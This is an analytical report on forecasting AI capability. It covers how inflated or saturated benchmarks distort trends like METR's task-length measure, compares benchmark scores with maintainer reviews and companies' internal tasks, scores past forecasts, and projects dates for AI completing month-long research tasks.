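If reported scores double every $T$ months and are always $k$ times too high, real capability reaches any given level $T\log_2 k$ months later than reported. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is four months if scores are twice too high and a year if they are eight times too high.

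Now suppose that the inflation itself doubles every $D$ months. The real doubling time is longer than the reported one:

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{real}}}=\frac{1}{T}-\frac{1}{D}$$

If the reported figure doubles every four months and its inflation doubles every year, real capability grows by $1/4 - 1/12 = 1/6$ of a doubling per month, so it doubles every six months. Over three years, the reported figure grows 512-fold and real capability grows 64-fold. If the inflation doubles as fast as the reported figure, real capability isn't growing.

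Benchmark results could become more inflated. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks that a program can score, such as coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Scores on benchmarks made of such easily scored tasks may therefore rise faster than the model's other abilities improve.

A re-test at one date measures only $k$. To measure $D$, researchers have to repeat the same comparison at several dates.

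### METR's task-length trend

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the trend that forecasters use most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. It is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This report calls it "task length" to avoid confusion with the horizon of a forecast. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task length of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

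METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success against the time people needed, and uses the curve to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. For GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

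METR's estimates of how fast task length doubles have shortened:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| Larger set of tasks, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Update of November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The first three figures come from METR (2026). The last comes from coverage of METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tasks are much longer than the old ones, and most of the human times are estimates.

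#### How solid the trend is

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times. METR had treated each time as exact, ignored people's failed attempts, and used rough estimates where nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, and would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another.

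By the formula for constant inflation, a factor of 2.3 shifts forecast dates by only about four months at the current doubling time, in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised task lengths by 28% to 47%, which makes the forecast dates one to two months earlier. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The public data can't rule out this bias, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

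The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend therefore overstates progress for the period when models passed through that range. Outside that range, the relationship is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for the recent part of the trend, though there were too few of the longest tasks to conclude much about them.

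### How a saturated benchmark hides progress

Inflation makes scores too high, but a benchmark with no hard questions left makes progress look too slow. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, about the share in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, and no model can pass them. Suppose also that each new model halves the previous model's error rate on the other 84%.

| Model | Errors on sound tasks | Score on all tasks | Gain |
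|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50.4% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 67.2% | 16.8 points |
| 3 | 10% | 75.6% | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 5% | 79.8% | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5% | 81.9% | 2.1 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would report that progress had nearly stopped, even though each model made half as many errors as the one before.

METR's measure had a similar problem in 2026, but it became imprecise instead of flat. Claude Opus 4.6, from early that year, had an estimated task length of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling time METR gave then, this range covers nearly 16 months of progress. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

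Harder tasks solve this but can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and kept the same analysis, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The range for the older estimate was 129 to 211 days, so the difference could be partly noise.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Another study, METR (2026), compared a benchmark score with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program. Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers were not told who or what had written the changes.

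The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so reviewing is noisy, and METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, the model scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

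This is strong evidence that the benchmark's scores are too high, but only weak evidence that they rise too fast. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the benchmark's, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that the benchmark's scores rise too fast. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

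Putting this result into the formula as $k = 2$ and adding four months to METR's trend would be wrong, because the result halves a pass rate and the trend measures task length. If maintainers rejected half of a model's passing work on tasks of every length, the model could never succeed more than half the time, and its 50% task length would fall to almost nothing.

### Tests on companies' own work

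The largest gaps are between benchmark results and performance on the work that AI companies give their own models. OpenAI published data on such work in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

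The leading models have a similar success rate on METR's tasks of about 40 hours and on OpenAI's tasks a tenth to a twentieth as long. If that gap is constant, AI is 12 to 16 months further behind on OpenAI's tasks than METR's chart suggests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the comparison at an 80% success rate, where the gap is larger. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of 18 or 19 months.

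These ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. They are also very sensitive to the share of tasks that are impossible, an objection Naam responds to. An employee may ask for something that can't be done, or describe it so badly that no one could do it. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

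If 15% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, a model must solve 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. If a model solves 50% of sound tasks at one length and 80% at a fifth of that length, its odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1. On the kind of curve METR uses, reaching 94%, or odds of 16:1, takes another fivefold cut in length. So 15% of bad tasks can make a model's 80% task length look five times shorter without any difference in its ability. METR's tasks have clear instructions and few such cases.

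Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which matters more for forecasts. From June to October 2026, the task length on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If this continues, the trend itself is inflated, and delays would get longer every year. So far the evidence is four months of data from one company. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less and whose best model scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index.

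Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own benchmark index. Epoch regularly extrapolates such indices, so it had no motive to reach this result.

METR's November update also added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgement tasks too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year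 earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". There are still too few judgement tasks to fit a trend.

### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters of AI progress can be scored like entrants in an M competition, because many of them published numerical forecasts before the outcomes were known.

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project | Fast gains during 2025 | 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% |
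| Fast-progress arguments, early 2025 | A task length of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 | 12 hours within five weeks, and about a working week by November |
| AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold by November | An estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic |

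Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The second row is from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by ryan_greenblatt (2025), who had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling but had not made a firm prediction. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

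The third row is the best test because Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had given a full range in advance. At the time, the best model had a task length of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. By March the forecast already looked much too low.

Continuing a past trend is the natural baseline, as Naive 2 is for time series, but the forecast depends on which trend is used. Starting from five hours, doubling every 196 days gives about 18 hours after a year, and doubling every 131 days gives about 35. The second figure is close to a working week, so the recent trend would have beaten both the long-run trend and Cotra's informed guess, though METR published the 131-day figure two weeks after her forecast. This is one outcome on a set of tasks that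 METR has since changed, and in 2025 a forecaster who expected a sharp acceleration would have done worse than the trend.

The last row is a softer result than the others, because the outcome is itself an estimate, and a disputed one.

### The case for heavy discounts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compiled the list of leaks in machine-learning-based science, are the best-known advocates of discounting benchmarks. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that a high score on an exam or a coding test is weak evidence of how useful a system is in a profession, and that useful systems take a long time to spread through an economy. Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

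Nearly all the evidence from real work suggests that benchmark results overstate how well AI does such work. Maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed the tests, OpenAI's agents did much worse on employees' tasks than on METR's, and the leading models failed Epoch's test. METR warns that an eight-hour task length doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Its tasks are clearly specified and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

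Forecasts based on a benchmark trend also depend on the result chosen as the target. The AI Futures Project has used METR's trend to forecast the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what task length an automated coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had cut the required length at 80% success from three years to one because a new model was impressive. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier.

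### The case for extrapolating

Forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks can reply that most of these criticisms concern the level of performance, and that a benchmark can be a poor guide to what AI can do today but a good guide to how fast it is improving. METR's merge study compared trends as well as levels, but found only weak evidence of a slower trend. Naam's evidence of a slower trend covers only four months at one company.

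Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, which is the principle behind forecasting competitions. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A forecaster who discounted those trends at the start of 2026 would have done badly. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects and lacks the clean scoring that critics blame for inflated results on other benchmarks, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

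Discounting a field's reported results because of its past failures is risky, since pure machine-learning methods came last in the M4 forecasting competition but won M5 two years later.

The boldest extrapolation depends on AI speeding up its own development. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

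The AI Futures Project drew a similar conclusion. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They tried several methods:

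| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's own model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

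The five measurements aren't independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment, which the forecasters call their biggest single source of evidence.

METR's figure of about two is also uncertain. Its main estimate is that the rate at which Anthropic's models gained points on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9-fold, from about 15 points a year to 29. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With a 1.9-fold rise, that gives $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$, which matches the forecasters' 1.7. The two ends of the range give 1.08 and 2.5, so AI's contribution could be almost nothing or much larger than the forecasters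 assumed.

Outsiders can't narrow this down because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers saw that evidence, so their conclusion deserves more weight than the published numbers alone would justify. But readers have to trust a result they can't re-run, which forecasting competitions were set up to avoid.

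### Putting the discounts into a forecast

The two sides can use the same arithmetic with different assumptions. Suppose we want to forecast when AI will complete half of the research tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours. A forecast based on METR's chart starts at about 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. One based on OpenAI's internal work starts at about three hours.

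| Assumption | Starting length | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend at face value | 40 hours | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| Constant gap, progress twice as fast from now on | 3 hours | 1.8 months | October 2027 |
| Constant gap | 3 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| Gap doubles every year | 3 hours | 5.1 months | May 2029 |
| Gap doubles every six months | 3 hours | 9 months | March 2031 |

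These dates are rough and assume steady exponential growth. A 13-fold gap between benchmark and workplace delays the forecast by 13 months if it stays constant, and by almost four years if it doubles every six months. Doubling the pace of progress would offset most of the delay from a constant gap. Repeating OpenAI's measurement every few months on a fixed set of tasks would therefore narrow the forecast more than another benchmark score would.
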